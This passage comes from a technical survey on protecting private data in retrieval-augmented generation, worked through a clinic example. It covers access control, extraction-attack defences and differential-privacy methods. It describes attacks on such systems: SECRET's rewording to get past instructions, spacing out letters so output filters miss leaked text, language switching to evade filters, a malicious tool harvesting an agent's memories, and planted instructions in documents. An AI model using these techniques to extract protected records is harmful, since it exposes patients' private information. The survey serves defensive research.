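| Weber's note: name, date of birth, numbness, diabetes | Doctors | 0.80 |
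| Handout on other diabetes drugs | Everyone | 0.75 |
| Parking at the clinic | Everyone | 0.00 |

Dr Lang gets the leaflet and the remark about nausea. What Ms Roth gets depends on when the software checks her permissions:

- If it ranks all the passages first and then checks, it selects the leaflet and Weber's note, removes the note, and returns only the leaflet. Ms Roth misses the handout that would have answered her question. The gap also gives something away. If she asks about a rare illness and gets nothing back, she can guess that patient notes about it took both places.
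- If it checks first, it ranks only the three passages she may read and returns the leaflet and the handout. She would get the same result if the clinic had no patient notes at all, so the search reveals nothing about Weber.
- If it puts the top two passages in the prompt and tells the model that Ms Roth is a receptionist, Weber's note is already in front of the model, and only the model's obedience protects it. SECRET, the attack by He and colleagues, gets past such instructions by trying different wordings. Ms Roth could also claim to be Dr Lang, which the model cannot verify.

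The system has to check a user's permissions before it ranks search results, using the identity from the login rather than anything in the conversation. It also has to check permissions before reusing a saved answer, because giving one user's answer to another skips the search and its permission check.

Checking permissions first can slow the search. Large vector databases usually find similar passages by following links between neighbours, which works poorly when the user isn't allowed to read most of them. Building a separate index for every combination of permissions is faster but requires many copies. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes a compromise that copies and merges groups of passages within a storage budget. The software builds a fast index for large groups and scans small ones passage by passage. The paper leaves open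 how to update these indexes when new documents arrive or the operator withdraws permissions. A doctor who has left the clinic could therefore keep reading notes until the index is updated.

Datastores that hold a graph need more checks, because Ms Roth might start from "metformin", which she is allowed to look up, and follow a link to Weber. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks permissions at every step through the graph.

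Access control fails when an attacker acts through someone who has permission. The malicious tool in "Leakage from the long-term memory of agents" got Weber's memories this way, because her own agent fetched them for it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a document open to everyone can also contain planted instructions, and describes newer systems that check permissions again just before the text enters the prompt. The second check would catch permissions that had changed since the first, but it would not stop instructions in a document the user is allowed to read.

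Access control nevertheless appears to work well. Liu and colleagues report that attackers who adapted to the defence recovered protected information in 4% of the papers that measured whether a system blocks unauthorised access, compared with 38% of those that measured copied text. Weaker testing may explain part of the gap, because most of the 118 papers did not use adaptive attackers.

### Limiting what a search returns

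Permission checks do not stop Dr Lang, or an intruder with her password, from copying every note she is allowed to read. The remaining defences try to limit how much a permitted user can extract.

A system can reject suspicious questions before the search. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a language model that judged intent blocked most attack queries, but not those from the IKEA attack. Such screening can also block legitimate users. In tests by He and colleagues, a detector caught the SECRET attack's prompts for two of four models but also flagged 96.1% of a set of complex, harmless prompts. A filter that Liu and colleagues describe blocked extraction requests in English but still let data leak in 7.5% of cases in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili.

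A similarity threshold removes passages that match the question poorly, even if they are among the top k. Many attacks use strange queries that resemble nothing in the datastore, so a threshold leaves them with little. The benchmark measured how many different passages each attack retrieved, as a share of all the passages it retrieved, averaged over four datasets:

| Attack | No defence | With threshold |
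|---|---|---|
| Random text | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Queries optimised towards random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| Queries steered away from everything already stolen | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak, a later version of RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |

The threshold more than halved the most productive attack but had little effect on CopyBreak, which builds its queries from stolen passages. IKEA's share rose, probably because the threshold removed poor matches that the attack had retrieved repeatedly. A cut-off of 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly all the attacks, but ordinary questions retrieved a much smaller share of the useful passages as the cut-off rose from 0.3 to 0.7. This is the benchmark's only measurement of how much a defence worsens results for ordinary users.

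Other studies also found that thresholds do substantial harm to ordinary use. Liu and colleagues report that the threshold in the 2024 experiments by Zeng and colleagues lowered the ROUGE-L score of ordinary answers from 0.39 to 0.13. He and colleagues set a threshold that removed about half of the relevant documents, and SECRET still extracted 24.6% of the datastore using the minimum number of queries that a perfect attack would need.

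Mixing public documents into the datastore is meant to make an attacker's queries return worthless text. He et al. tested mixtures ranging from one public document for every five medical dialogues to one for every dialogue. With the same minimum number of queries, the SECRET attack extracted between 21.3% and 23.6% of the dialogues with every mixture. In a longer attack, the total extracted fell from 44.2% to 33.5% as the share of public text grew. Once SECRET has found one private document, it searches nearby, where there are few public documents, so the public text mainly made it harder to find new groups of private documents later on. A clinic that added one public document for every dialogue would double the size of its datastore for a modest benefit.

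### Limiting what the model repeats

The easiest defence to add at the next stage is an instruction not to repeat the retrieved text. It works well against attacks with fixed wording. In the experiments by He and colleagues, five older attacks extracted between 15% and 39% of the dialogues through GPT-4o mini without such an instruction and nothing with it. The SECRET attack's total extraction fell only from 48.3% to 45.7%. Four different instructions each changed SECRET's early extraction by less than three percentage points, and three of them increased it. The older attacks still partly succeeded against DeepSeek-V3, which followed the instruction less reliably.

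A second model can also rewrite the retrieved passages before the main model sees them. He and colleagues tested two versions of this approach on GPT-4o mini. They had GPT-5.4 compare the answers to ordinary questions with those from the unprotected system, where a score of 50% would mean the answers were equally good.

| Treatment of the retrieved text | Extracted early | Extracted in total | Ordinary answers preferred over the unprotected system's |
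|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| Rephrased | 21.6% | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| Summarised | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Summarising stopped all near-verbatim extraction but made most answers worse. The extracted summaries still had a semantic similarity of 0.911 to the original documents. He and colleagues infer from this that much sensitive information remained, but the score may also reflect a shared topic, so it doesn't show whether names or dates survived.

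Telling the main model to summarise requires no second model, but it worked unevenly in the benchmark. Against an attack that used random tokens, it cut the overlap between answers and stored text from 100% to 4% on Vietnamese medical texts, but only from 61% to 36% on Chinese ones.

Summaries cover a whole passage, including parts that have nothing to do with the question. KFS-RAG, the defence that Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, instead replaces the retrieved passages with a few facts chosen for the question. If Dr Lang's question about metformin retrieved Weber's whole note, it would work roughly like this:

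1. A small, old language model, GPT-2, drafts an answer from the note. The software follows the model's attention, a measure of which words influenced which others, and picks the three phrases that contributed most to the draft. These might be "type 2 diabetes", "metformin" and "nausea".
2. It removes each phrase from the note in turn and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same draft. It keeps the phrase whose removal matters most, perhaps "metformin".
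3. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, extracts short facts about that keyword, such as "The patient stopped metformin because of nausea".
4. The main model answers from these facts and never sees the note, including Weber's name and her request about her employer.

The table compares this with the unprotected system and with a variant that used randomly chosen keywords. Answer quality is again the ROUGE-L score.

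| Data | Measure | No defence | KFS-RAG | Random keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-domain questions | Chunks recovered | 70.8% | 21.0% | 20.7% |
| | Answer quality | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.063 |
| Questions that combine several facts | Chunks recovered | 21.5% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| | Answer quality | 0.593 | 0.474 | 0.070 |
| Medical conversations | Chunks recovered | 43.5% | 16.4% | 17.5% |
| | Answer quality | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.121 |

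Random keywords protected the text about as well as carefully chosen ones. The protection therefore seems to come from sending little text to the main model, while careful keyword choice preserves the answers. The medical scores are weak evidence about quality, because the model scored 0.113 without any retrieval. On questions that combine several facts, KFS-RAG reduced answer quality by a fifth.

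Zhang and colleagues conclude that instructions to ignore or refuse extraction requests reduce leakage mainly by making answers less useful. Their results support this for open-domain questions, where such an instruction scored 0.093 for quality against 0.140 for KFS-RAG, with about the same leakage. But on questions that combine several facts, the instruction scored almost as well as KFS-RAG (0.465 against 0.474) and leaked less than half as much. These tests used only five fixed attack wordings, and the results for SECRET suggest that an adaptive attacker would get around the instruction more easily than recover missing text.

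KFS-RAG added about 0.6 seconds to a six-second answer, because the shorter prompt saved most of the time the extra steps took. The second model still reads the full passages, so a clinic that used an outside service for that step would send it patient notes. Zhang and colleagues tested only single questions, and an attacker could collect different facts by asking several. The method also can't help when the private fact is the answer, as when Ms Roth asks why Anna Weber stopped taking metformin.

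### Filtering the finished answer

An output filter compares the answer with the retrieved text and blocks the answer if the two are too similar, or it finds and removes patterns such as phone numbers. It leaves the search and the model unchanged. However, a strict filter also blocks legitimate quotations, which a doctor may need when checking the wording of a note.

An output filter can miss leaked text if the model changes its format. He and colleagues had the model put a space between every two letters and removed the spaces afterwards. Filters based on wording or meaning detected none of these answers, and the SECRET attack extracted almost as much as before.

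An attacker can also extract hidden facts without getting the system to copy text. Liu and colleagues built a filter that blocked repeated runs of eight words or word pieces, which eliminated longer copied passages. An attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B, a leak that a test for copied text alone would have missed.

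### How well researchers have tested these defences

Bodea and colleagues reviewed 72 papers and scored the defences in them from 0 to 1 on relevance and maturity. Relevance measures how much attention a defence received. Maturity is the average of three shares: papers that released code, papers that tested on more than one dataset, and papers that discussed the cost of deployment.

| Defence | Relevance | Maturity |
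|---|---|---|
| Removing personal details before storage | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control for the vector database | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Similarity thresholds and other distance measures | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synthetic data | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The defences that researchers recommend most often are among the least tested. Eight papers proposed access control for the vector database, and together they met about 4 of 24 criteria (a score of 0.17). The low score reflects the papers more than access control itself, which has a long history in other databases. The high score for synthetic data comes from a single paper.

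Bodea and colleagues conclude that work on mitigation is still in an "ideation" phase. About 40% of the papers released code, and 24% discussed practical matters such as speed. They found no experiments that combined defences at several stages, and very few on live systems. They also found no work on how redaction and access control could support each other, for example by letting Ms Roth search a redacted version of the clinic's notes while Dr Lang searches the originals.

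That review's literature search ended in July 2025, and many more defences have appeared since. The survey by Liu and colleagues, which includes papers up to July 2026, suggests that testing has lagged behind the new defences. Only 21 of the 118 papers it covers used the disclosure or reconstruction of protected content as their main measure of success.

### What permitted users can still work out

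Access control is meant to keep people from documents they have no right to see. Its rules can be exact, and an operator can test whether Ms Roth's searches ever return a patient note. A different problem arises when users have a right to the answers but not to everything the answers reveal together.

Suppose the clinic lets receptionists ask for totals to help plan appointments, but not for individual notes. On Monday, Ms Roth asks how many patients have type 2 diabetes, and the answer is 41. Weber is the only new patient on Tuesday, and when Ms Roth asks again on Wednesday, the answer is 42. If nothing else has changed, she now knows Weber's diagnosis. She was allowed to ask both questions, and an output filter would have found no names or copied text in the answers.

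Summaries of several documents pose the same risk when one person's details affect the wording. The clinic would have to limit how much any one patient's record can change an answer, and track what a series of answers reveals. Refusing totals for small groups would not help, since groups of 41 and 42 are both large.

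## Differential privacy for a single answer

Ms Roth could work out Anna Weber's diagnosis because the clinic's system gave her exact totals. If the system added random noise to each total, a difference of one patient would reveal much less. Differential privacy builds on this idea and guarantees an explicit limit on how much one record can affect what anybody sees.

### What the guarantee says

Take two datastores, D and D′, that are identical except for one protected unit, for example one document. A randomised system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

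Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability of a result with the document, and the right side limits it using the probability without the document. Since e is about 2.72, at ε = 1 one document can make any result at most about 2.72 times as likely, plus δ. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the documents could not influence the output.

Suppose Ms Roth already knows that 41 other patients have diabetes and wants to know whether Weber is the 42nd. The system can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with a scale of 1/ε. At ε = 1, the system shows a figure of 42 or more half the time if Weber has diabetes and 18% of the time if she doesn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.72, the highest that ε = 1 allows. Ms Roth learns a little but can't be sure, and a figure that is off by one or two is still accurate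 enough for planning appointments.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008) notes that when ε is small, a test for one person's presence in the data can hardly do better than chance. If ε = 1 covers all of the insurer's questions and δ is negligible, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of absent letters can correctly flag at most 2.7% of those present. Without differential privacy, the Interrogation Attack correctly flagged at least 26%.

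The δ term allows for rare failures, which can be serious even when δ is small. With δ = 10⁻⁴, a system could satisfy the definition while publishing each stored document in full with a probability of one in 10,000. On a datastore of 200,000 conversations, it would release 20 complete conversations per answer on average. No serious method works this way, but the definition rules it out only if δ is far smaller than one divided by the number of documents.

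### Choosing a word instead of a number

A system that writes text has to choose between words, and nobody can add 0.7 to a word. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, makes such choices privately. It gives every option v a score u(D, v) and picks v with a probability proportional to

exp(ε · u(D, v) / (2Δ))

where Δ is the most that one document can change any score. Options with high scores usually win, but every option has some chance.

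Suppose that, of the clinic's patients who stopped metformin, 12 switched to sitagliptin, 9 to gliclazide and only Weber to acarbose. Each drug's score is the number of patients who switched to it, so Δ is 1. At ε = 1, the mechanism picks sitagliptin 81.5% of the time, gliclazide 18.2% and acarbose 0.33%. Without Weber's record, it would still pick acarbose 0.20% of the time, so someone who sees "acarbose" learns almost nothing about whether any patient takes it.

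Once the system has made a private choice, it can process the result without further privacy loss. It can translate the drug's name, put it into a letter or include it in a prompt. If the choice barely depends on Weber's record, nothing computed from the choice alone can depend on it more. This property, called post-processing, doesn't cover later steps that read the private documents again. Looking up who takes sitagliptin, for instance, would be a new use of the data.

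### Why noise doesn't fit an ordinary RAG answer

In an ordinary RAG system, one document can determine the answer. If Dr Lang asks why Weber stopped metformin, the model writes "nausea" almost every time when her note is in the prompt, and something else when it isn't. Language models choose words partly at random, but this doesn't protect anyone when a single document moves a word's probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

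Applying the exponential mechanism to whole answers doesn't work either. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that a model can choose each token from about 50,000, so there are 50,000¹⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁷, possible ten-token answers. Nearly all are nonsense, but together they would be far more likely to be selected than the few good ones.

Researchers get around the first problem by running the model several times, with different documents in each prompt, and combining the results. Each document then influences only one run, so it has only one vote. The number of options still matters. Suppose the software used the exponential mechanism to choose one token from 50,000 at ε = 1, and all the votes went to the same token. That token would need 22 votes to win more than half the time. With 11 votes it would win 0.5% of the time, and with one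 vote it would win about as rarely as a token with no votes.

Privacy loss also adds up across separate choices. At ε = 1 per token, a 100-token answer would have a total ε of 100. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid using privacy budget on every token or choosing from the whole vocabulary.

### DPSparseVoteRAG: paying only for words that need the documents

The first system in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) held a private vote on every token. When asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, it produced "The Great Gatsby is a" and ran out of privacy budget. A model can repeat a title from the question without retrieving anything, so the system had used its budget on words that revealed nothing about the documents.

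Their improved version, DPSparseVoteRAG, works like this with 50 voters:

1. The retriever fetches the 50 most relevant documents, and the software deals them out at random to 50 groups of one. Larger groups are possible.
2. To choose the next token, the model runs once without any documents and once for each group. Every run also sees the question and the answer so far.
3. The software counts how many groups chose the same token as the run without documents. It adds noise to the count and compares it with a noisy threshold of about 25.
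4. If the count is above the threshold, the system outputs the token from the run without documents, at no charge.
5. If not, the groups hold a private vote. The software considers only the most popular tokens, adds noise to their counts and outputs the winner. This uses up part of the budget.
6. The answer ends when the model chooses to stop, when it reaches a maximum length or when the budget is gone.

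Suppose the answer so far is "Patients at this clinic often stop metformin because of". Without documents, the model would continue with "diarrhoea", but only 12 groups agree, so the software takes a vote among the groups and "nausea" wins with 30. The earlier word "metformin" used no privacy budget because 48 groups agreed with the run without documents. Each private token, such as "nausea", uses 2 of the total budget of ε = 10, so the system can produce five such tokens.

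The tests in step 3 can use no privacy budget because of the sparse vector technique, a standard method that uses budget only when a noisy comparison comes out the unusual way. Assigning documents to groups at random also matters for the proof. If the software grouped documents by rank, a new document at the top of the list could push all the others into different groups and change many votes. With random groups, the cases with and without the new document can be matched in the proof so that only one vote differs.

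Koga and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with Wikipedia as the datastore and three small models. They varied ε from 2 to 40 and kept δ at 10⁻⁴. DPSparseVoteRAG mostly beat the same model without retrieval once ε reached 10. With OPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, DPSparseVoteRAG's best accuracy on TriviaQA was 48% at ε = 5, 57% at ε = 10 and 61% at ε = 40. The version that voted on every token reached 40%, 49% and 51% at the same values of ε.

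Two choices make these results better than a clinic could expect. For each ε, the researchers report the best combination of the number of voters and the privacy budget per token, which they could find only by comparing results on the questions. At ε = 10, the OPT scores ranged from 28% to 57% depending on these settings. A clinic would have to choose its settings without that comparison, or use some of its privacy budget to find them. The researchers also left out every question with fewer than 20 supporting documents, because they expected differentially private methods to fail on those questions.

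The method is slow because it runs the model 51 times for every token. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) reports 258.9 seconds per answer on questions about European Court of Human Rights cases, compared with 8.35 seconds for ordinary RAG. The runs can share a processor, which probably explains why the slowdown was about 30-fold rather than 50-fold.

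DPSparseVoteRAG had mixed results on quality. With Qwen3-4B at ε = 10, it scored 93.5 out of 100 on the court cases, compared with 97.3 for ordinary RAG and 90.2 for the model alone. With the smaller Llama 3 1B, it scored 42.4, compared with 97.2 for ordinary RAG and 25.7 for the model alone.

Leakage increased sharply with ε. Yao and colleagues attacked a datastore of web pages, sending each query up to ten times, and extracted 358 items from ordinary RAG. From DPSparseVoteRAG they extracted none at ε = 1, 33 at ε = 5, 79 at ε = 10 and 203 at ε = 20. These values of ε apply to one answer, so the guarantee for ten attempts is weaker (see "Differential privacy over many questions").

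Yao and colleagues conclude that differential privacy may be more than a system needs to stop current attacks. They propose multiplying all embeddings by the same secret random matrix before the search, which adds about a second per answer. On the court cases, this method scored 95.4 with Qwen3-4B and leaked less than DPSparseVoteRAG. But the search still puts complete private passages into the prompt, and they tested the method only against certain attacks, so nothing limits what a new kind of attack could extract.

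### Sampling from all the documents at once

In *RAG with Differential Privacy*, Grislain (2024) makes both retrieval and generation private. Ordinary top-k retrieval is a problem because adding one document to the results pushes another out. Grislain instead uses the exponential mechanism to pick a similarity threshold that about k documents exceed, and retrieves everything above it. Once the threshold is fixed, whether a document is retrieved depends only on its own score.

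The model then runs once per retrieved document and once with public text. Grislain uses the probability that each run gives to every possible token, whereas a vote would record only each run's most likely token. The software caps how far any one document can raise or lower a token's score, adds up the scores and includes the run on public text with an adjustable weight. The exponential mechanism samples the next token using these totals. The public run gives high probability to ordinary, grammatical words, so the private documents only need to supply new information. Unlike DPSparseVoteRAG, this method uses some of the privacy budget on every token, so Grislain recommends questions with short answers.

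Grislain tested it on about 5,000 invented medical records with made-up illnesses and drugs, which no model could have seen in training. The records attributed one patient's twitching eyes and urge to eat socks to "Flumplenaxism". At ε ≈ 5 and δ = 10⁻³, the system could name this illness from its symptoms, but its accuracy became reasonable only for illnesses that appeared in at least 100 records. Grislain describes this as intended, since the method should suppress knowledge specific to one person. This δ is worryingly high, because on 5,000 records it would allow the publishing scheme described earlier to release five records per answer.

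### DP-KSA: private keywords, then a free answer

Tang and Wang's method, DP-KSA, avoids using privacy budget on each token of the answer. It builds on the observation that a few words are enough to answer most factual questions, and on a keyword technique that *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2023) applied to examples in a prompt.

The retriever fetches 80 documents, and the model writes a separate answer from each one. The software counts how many answers contain each word. Suppose that for a question about metformin, "nausea" appears in 61 answers, "diarrhoea" in 48, "stomach" in 45 and "dose" in 12. Replacing one document changes one answer, which can change each count by at most 1. The gap of 33 between "stomach" and "dose" can therefore change by at most 2, so the top three words would be the same with or without Weber's note.

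The software uses this in two steps. It first uses the exponential mechanism to choose how many keywords to release, favouring a number that is followed by a large gap. It then checks, with noise, whether the gap is larger than 2. If the check passes, it releases the keywords unchanged, and the model writes the final answer from only the question and the keywords. Because this last step is post-processing, the answer can be any length without further privacy loss. If the check fails, the model answers without any private information.

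A word that appears only in the answer from Weber's note has a count of 1, so no gap after it can exceed 2. The software sets the noise so that such a word is released with probability at most δ.

Tang and Wang tested DP-KSA on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, at ε from 1 to 8 and δ = 10⁻⁴. With Llama 3.2 3B on Natural Questions, the model alone scored 21.67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. DP-KSA scored 22.55 at ε = 2 and 25.18 at ε = 8. At ε = 1, it often did no better than the model alone, because the check on the gap frequently failed. On TriviaQA, it raised the same model's score from 55.12 to 56.92 at ε = 5.

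Tang and Wang call this a strong trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but gains of one to four points on 100 questions are small, and chance could account for some of them. The keywords made answers worse than no retrieval with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while DP-KSA at ε = 3 nearly matched ordinary RAG with a 32-billion-parameter model.

The larger model may have learned more of the answers in training. Koga and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of recent models typically includes Wikipedia, and this also applies to the tests of DP-KSA. A keyword such as "Imperial" can help a model produce a fact about Tokyo that it learned in training, but "nausea" cannot help it produce details of a patient who was not in its training data. Most correct answers in both collections are only one to four tokens long, which suits a method that passes on keywords. The method would be much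 less useful to a doctor who wants a summary of how patients responded to a change of dose.

| Method | What uses up the budget | Budget per answer | Model runs per answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | Tokens the model would not write without documents | ε 2–40, δ 10⁻⁴ | 31 to 51 for every token | Mostly beats no retrieval from ε = 10 |
| Grislain's method | The search and every token | ε ≈ 5, δ 10⁻³ | One per document, plus one, for every token | Reasonable accuracy if 100 records share the fact |
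| DP-KSA | The keywords and how many to release | ε 1–8, δ 10⁻⁴ | 81 complete answers | Small gains over no retrieval, mostly from ε = 2 |

The ε values in the table are not directly comparable, partly because the methods define a change of one document differently. All three methods' guarantees cover a single answer, as *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out for DPSparseVoteRAG. All three methods also treat each document as belonging to a different person.

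### Adding noise to the similarity scores

Arzanipour and colleagues propose making the search itself private, which would avoid running the model dozens of times. They argue that the model's answer would then be post-processing. But the search returns real documents, and Zhang shows that this conflicts with the definition of differential privacy. A datastore without Weber's note can never return the note, so the probability of that result is 0, and multiplying it by e^ε still gives 0. With her note in the datastore, a private search may therefore return it with a probability of at most δ. A search that met the definition would almost never return any real passage.

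Similarity scores are easier to protect because they are numbers. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds normally distributed noise to the cosine similarity between the question and every stored item, then clips the results to the range from −1 to 1. Replacing one item changes one score by at most 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2√(2 ln(2/δ))/ε.

At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise level is 1.08. That is larger than the difference between the scores in the clinic example, where the remark about Weber's nausea scored 0.94 and the parking information 0.00. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise level is 9.9, and nearly half of all passages would share the top score of 1 after the cut-off.

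The results fit this arithmetic. Razeghi and Rahimi tested noisy scores on FRAMES, a dataset whose questions require several Wikipedia articles. Without noise, retrieval raised accuracy by 5 to 21 percentage points. With noise, accuracy in six of the seven settings they highlight was lower than the same model's accuracy without retrieval, by up to 7 points, probably because irrelevant passages misled the model. In the seventh setting, at ε = 10, accuracy was 0.6 points higher than without retrieval.

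Even a good result would not have protected the clinic's notes, because fetching the text of the top-scoring passages reads the private data again and so is not post-processing. Razeghi and Rahimi acknowledge this and write that protecting private text would need a further mechanism. Their method suits services that show users only similarity scores, which the insurer could otherwise use to test whether Weber's letter is in the datastore. Its guarantee covers one set of scores for one question.

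### Why a fact in one record stays out of reach

Suppose Weber's note contains her ten-digit telephone number, which appears in no other document and not in the question. Let S be the set of all answers that contain this number. If her note were missing, the system could produce the number only by guessing, with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The definition then limits the probability with her note in place:

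Pr[answer contains the number] ≤ e^ε · 10⁻¹⁰ + δ

At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ plus δ. Koga and colleagues use a δ of 10⁻⁴, as do Tang and Wang. With that value, δ makes up nearly all of the limit, and the number would appear in at most about one answer in 10,000.

| ε | Limit from ε alone | Limit with δ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01% |
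| 20 | 0.049 | 4.9% |
| 40 | none | none |

This limit applies to every system that meets the definition, however good its model is and whoever is asking. It prevents an intruder from extracting the number, but it also prevents Dr Lang from looking it up. A system would need an ε of about 23 or more to recall such a number reliably, and the guarantee would then no longer protect the number.

Facts that are easier to guess get less protection. If a system without the note would name a rare illness in 0.1% of answers, then at ε = 5 a system with the note could name it in up to 15% of answers. The limit also weakens if the same number appears in several documents, such as copied notes.

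The same inequality hardly restricts a fact that many documents support. If 60 of the clinic's patients stopped metformin because of nausea, removing Weber's note leaves 59, and a private system can give the same answer in both cases. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about patients in general, such as which side effects are common or how many appointments to plan. For questions about one patient, the clinic would need an ordinary search with permission checks. Differential privacy also suits Weber's own agent poorly, because most of what she wants it to remember appears only once (see "Why research prototypes usually lack these protections").

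## Differential privacy over many questions

The private methods described so far limit what one answer reveals about Anna Weber, but Ms Roth can ask more than once. Suppose she asks 100 times how many patients have diabetes, and the system adds fresh noise at ε = 1 each time. The noise in one figure has a standard deviation of 1.4, enough to hide a difference of one patient. The noise in the average of 100 figures has a standard deviation of 0.14, so she can tell 41 patients from 42 almost with certainty. The system could store its first figure and repeat it, but she could still ask 100 slightly different questions.

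### How the losses add up

Composition is the rule for adding up privacy loss. If each of T answers satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the whole series satisfies (Tε, Tδ), even if the attacker chooses each question after reading the earlier answers. For one hundred answers at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the generic bound is therefore ε = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. Because e¹⁰⁰⁰ is a 435-digit number, this bound guarantees practically no privacy.

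The bound is a worst case, and the true loss may be smaller. When ε is small, advanced composition gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of T. In an October 2026 survey of privacy accounting, Zhang shows that this doesn't help here because the formula includes the term Tε(e^ε − 1), which is at least Tε once ε reaches 0.69. Even the best possible general rule lowers the total only slightly. For 100 answers, it gives about 83.5 instead of 100 at ε = 1, and 199.6 instead of 200 at ε = 2. From ε = 3 upwards, the reduction is less than 0.001. An analysis of one particular method might find a smaller total, but Zhang found no paper on single private answers that states a limit for a series of them.

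Random sampling is another standard way to save privacy budget. If the software searched only a random tenth of the datastore for each question, Weber's note would usually be absent, and each answer would reveal less about it. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the answers were consistently worse than those the same model gave without retrieval. With 50 useful documents in the datastore, a one-tenth sample contains about five of them, too few for a private vote. Keeping the total for 100 questions at ε = 10 also limited each answer to an ε of about 0.7.

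### Giving each document its own budget

Most documents are relevant to few questions, so charging every document for every question wastes budget. MURAG, a method by Wu and colleagues, keeps a separate account for each document. The operator chooses a privacy budget per answer, ε_q, and the number of times M that each document may be used. The software then works as follows:

1. It gives every document a budget of M × ε_q.
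2. When a question arrives, it ignores all documents with less than ε_q left.
3. Among the others, it selects those whose similarity to the question exceeds a fixed threshold.
4. It passes the k best of these to a method that produces one private answer, here a variant of DPSparseVoteRAG.
5. It subtracts ε_q from the budget of every document above the threshold, including any that were not among the k best.

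Each document can affect at most M answers, and each of those answers adds at most ε_q to the document's privacy loss. Its total loss is therefore at most M × ε_q, however many questions people ask. With M = 1 and ε_q = 10, the limit is still 10 after 100,000 questions.

The proof requires the threshold to be fixed in advance, so that only the score of Weber's note determines whether it passes. In an ordinary top-k search, whether a document is used also depends on the other documents in the datastore. The proof also requires a method with δ = 0, so Wu and colleagues changed the voting step of DPSparseVoteRAG.

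A single threshold low enough to find documents for a difficult question lets too many through for an easy one, and all of them use up privacy budget. A second version, MURAG-ADA, sets a threshold for each question. It divides the similarity scores into narrow bands and, starting with the best matches, adds up noisy counts of the documents in each band until the total reaches about k. Only documents in the counted bands use privacy budget for this step, which uses ε = 1 in the main experiments.

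Wu and colleagues tested both versions with three models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and a datastore of about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With M = 1 and a total ε of 10, both mostly outperformed the same model without retrieval on 100 questions. Running DPSparseVoteRAG separately on each question needed a total ε above 1,000 to match them. MURAG did better on unrelated questions, while MURAG-ADA did better on MQuAKE, a set of 400 questions in chains about the same people and things. As in the tests of DPSparseVoteRAG, these results are the best of several settings, so an operator would probably do worse.

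The next table shows how many of the retrieved documents were among the 50 most relevant to the question. The last row uses exact thresholds, without differential privacy.

| Threshold | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (MURAG) | 78.8% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| Private, one per question (MURAG-ADA) | 92.6% | 94.6% | 40.7% |
| Exact, one per question | 99.4% | 99.6% | 43.5% |

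On MQuAKE, even with exact thresholds, retrieval returned mostly less relevant documents, because each document could be used only once and earlier questions in the same chain had used the most relevant ones. Allowing five uses per document improved both the retrieved documents and the answers, but multiplied the total ε by five.

### How long a document lasts

MURAG retires documents instead of shutting down the system, so its usefulness depends on how often questions need the same documents. Zhang calculates the effect for independent questions. If a document is relevant to a share p of all questions and may be used once, the chance that it is still available for question t is (1 − p)^(t−1). This chance falls to one half after about seventy questions for p = 1% and after fewer than three for p = 25%.

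Suppose the clinic's staff ask 20 questions a day, and 1% of them concern patients who stopped metformin. Weber's note about stopping metformin would have an even chance of being gone after three and a half days. At a diabetes clinic, a note that mentions type 2 diabetes might match a quarter of all questions, and would probably be gone by the fourth question. If the clinic allowed five uses of each note, Weber's note would typically last about 470 questions and the type 2 diabetes note about 19, but the limit on privacy loss would rise from 10 to 50.

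Notes can be retired no matter who asks the questions, so an intruder's single question about diabetes could retire notes that Dr Lang needs the next day. The system also can't safely announce that a note has been retired, because the accounts depend on what is in the datastore. Dr Lang would get an answer based on other notes or on the model's general knowledge.

Wu and colleagues point out that if someone keeps repeating a question, only the first answer may be good. They suggest saving earlier answers and letting the system retrieve them like documents. This causes no further privacy loss, because the answers are already differentially private, but it doesn't help with a new question about the same note. Average scores can hide the decline in quality, since they combine answers from before and after the best documents ran out. Zhang recommends plotting answer quality against position in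 the series.

### Spending the budget once

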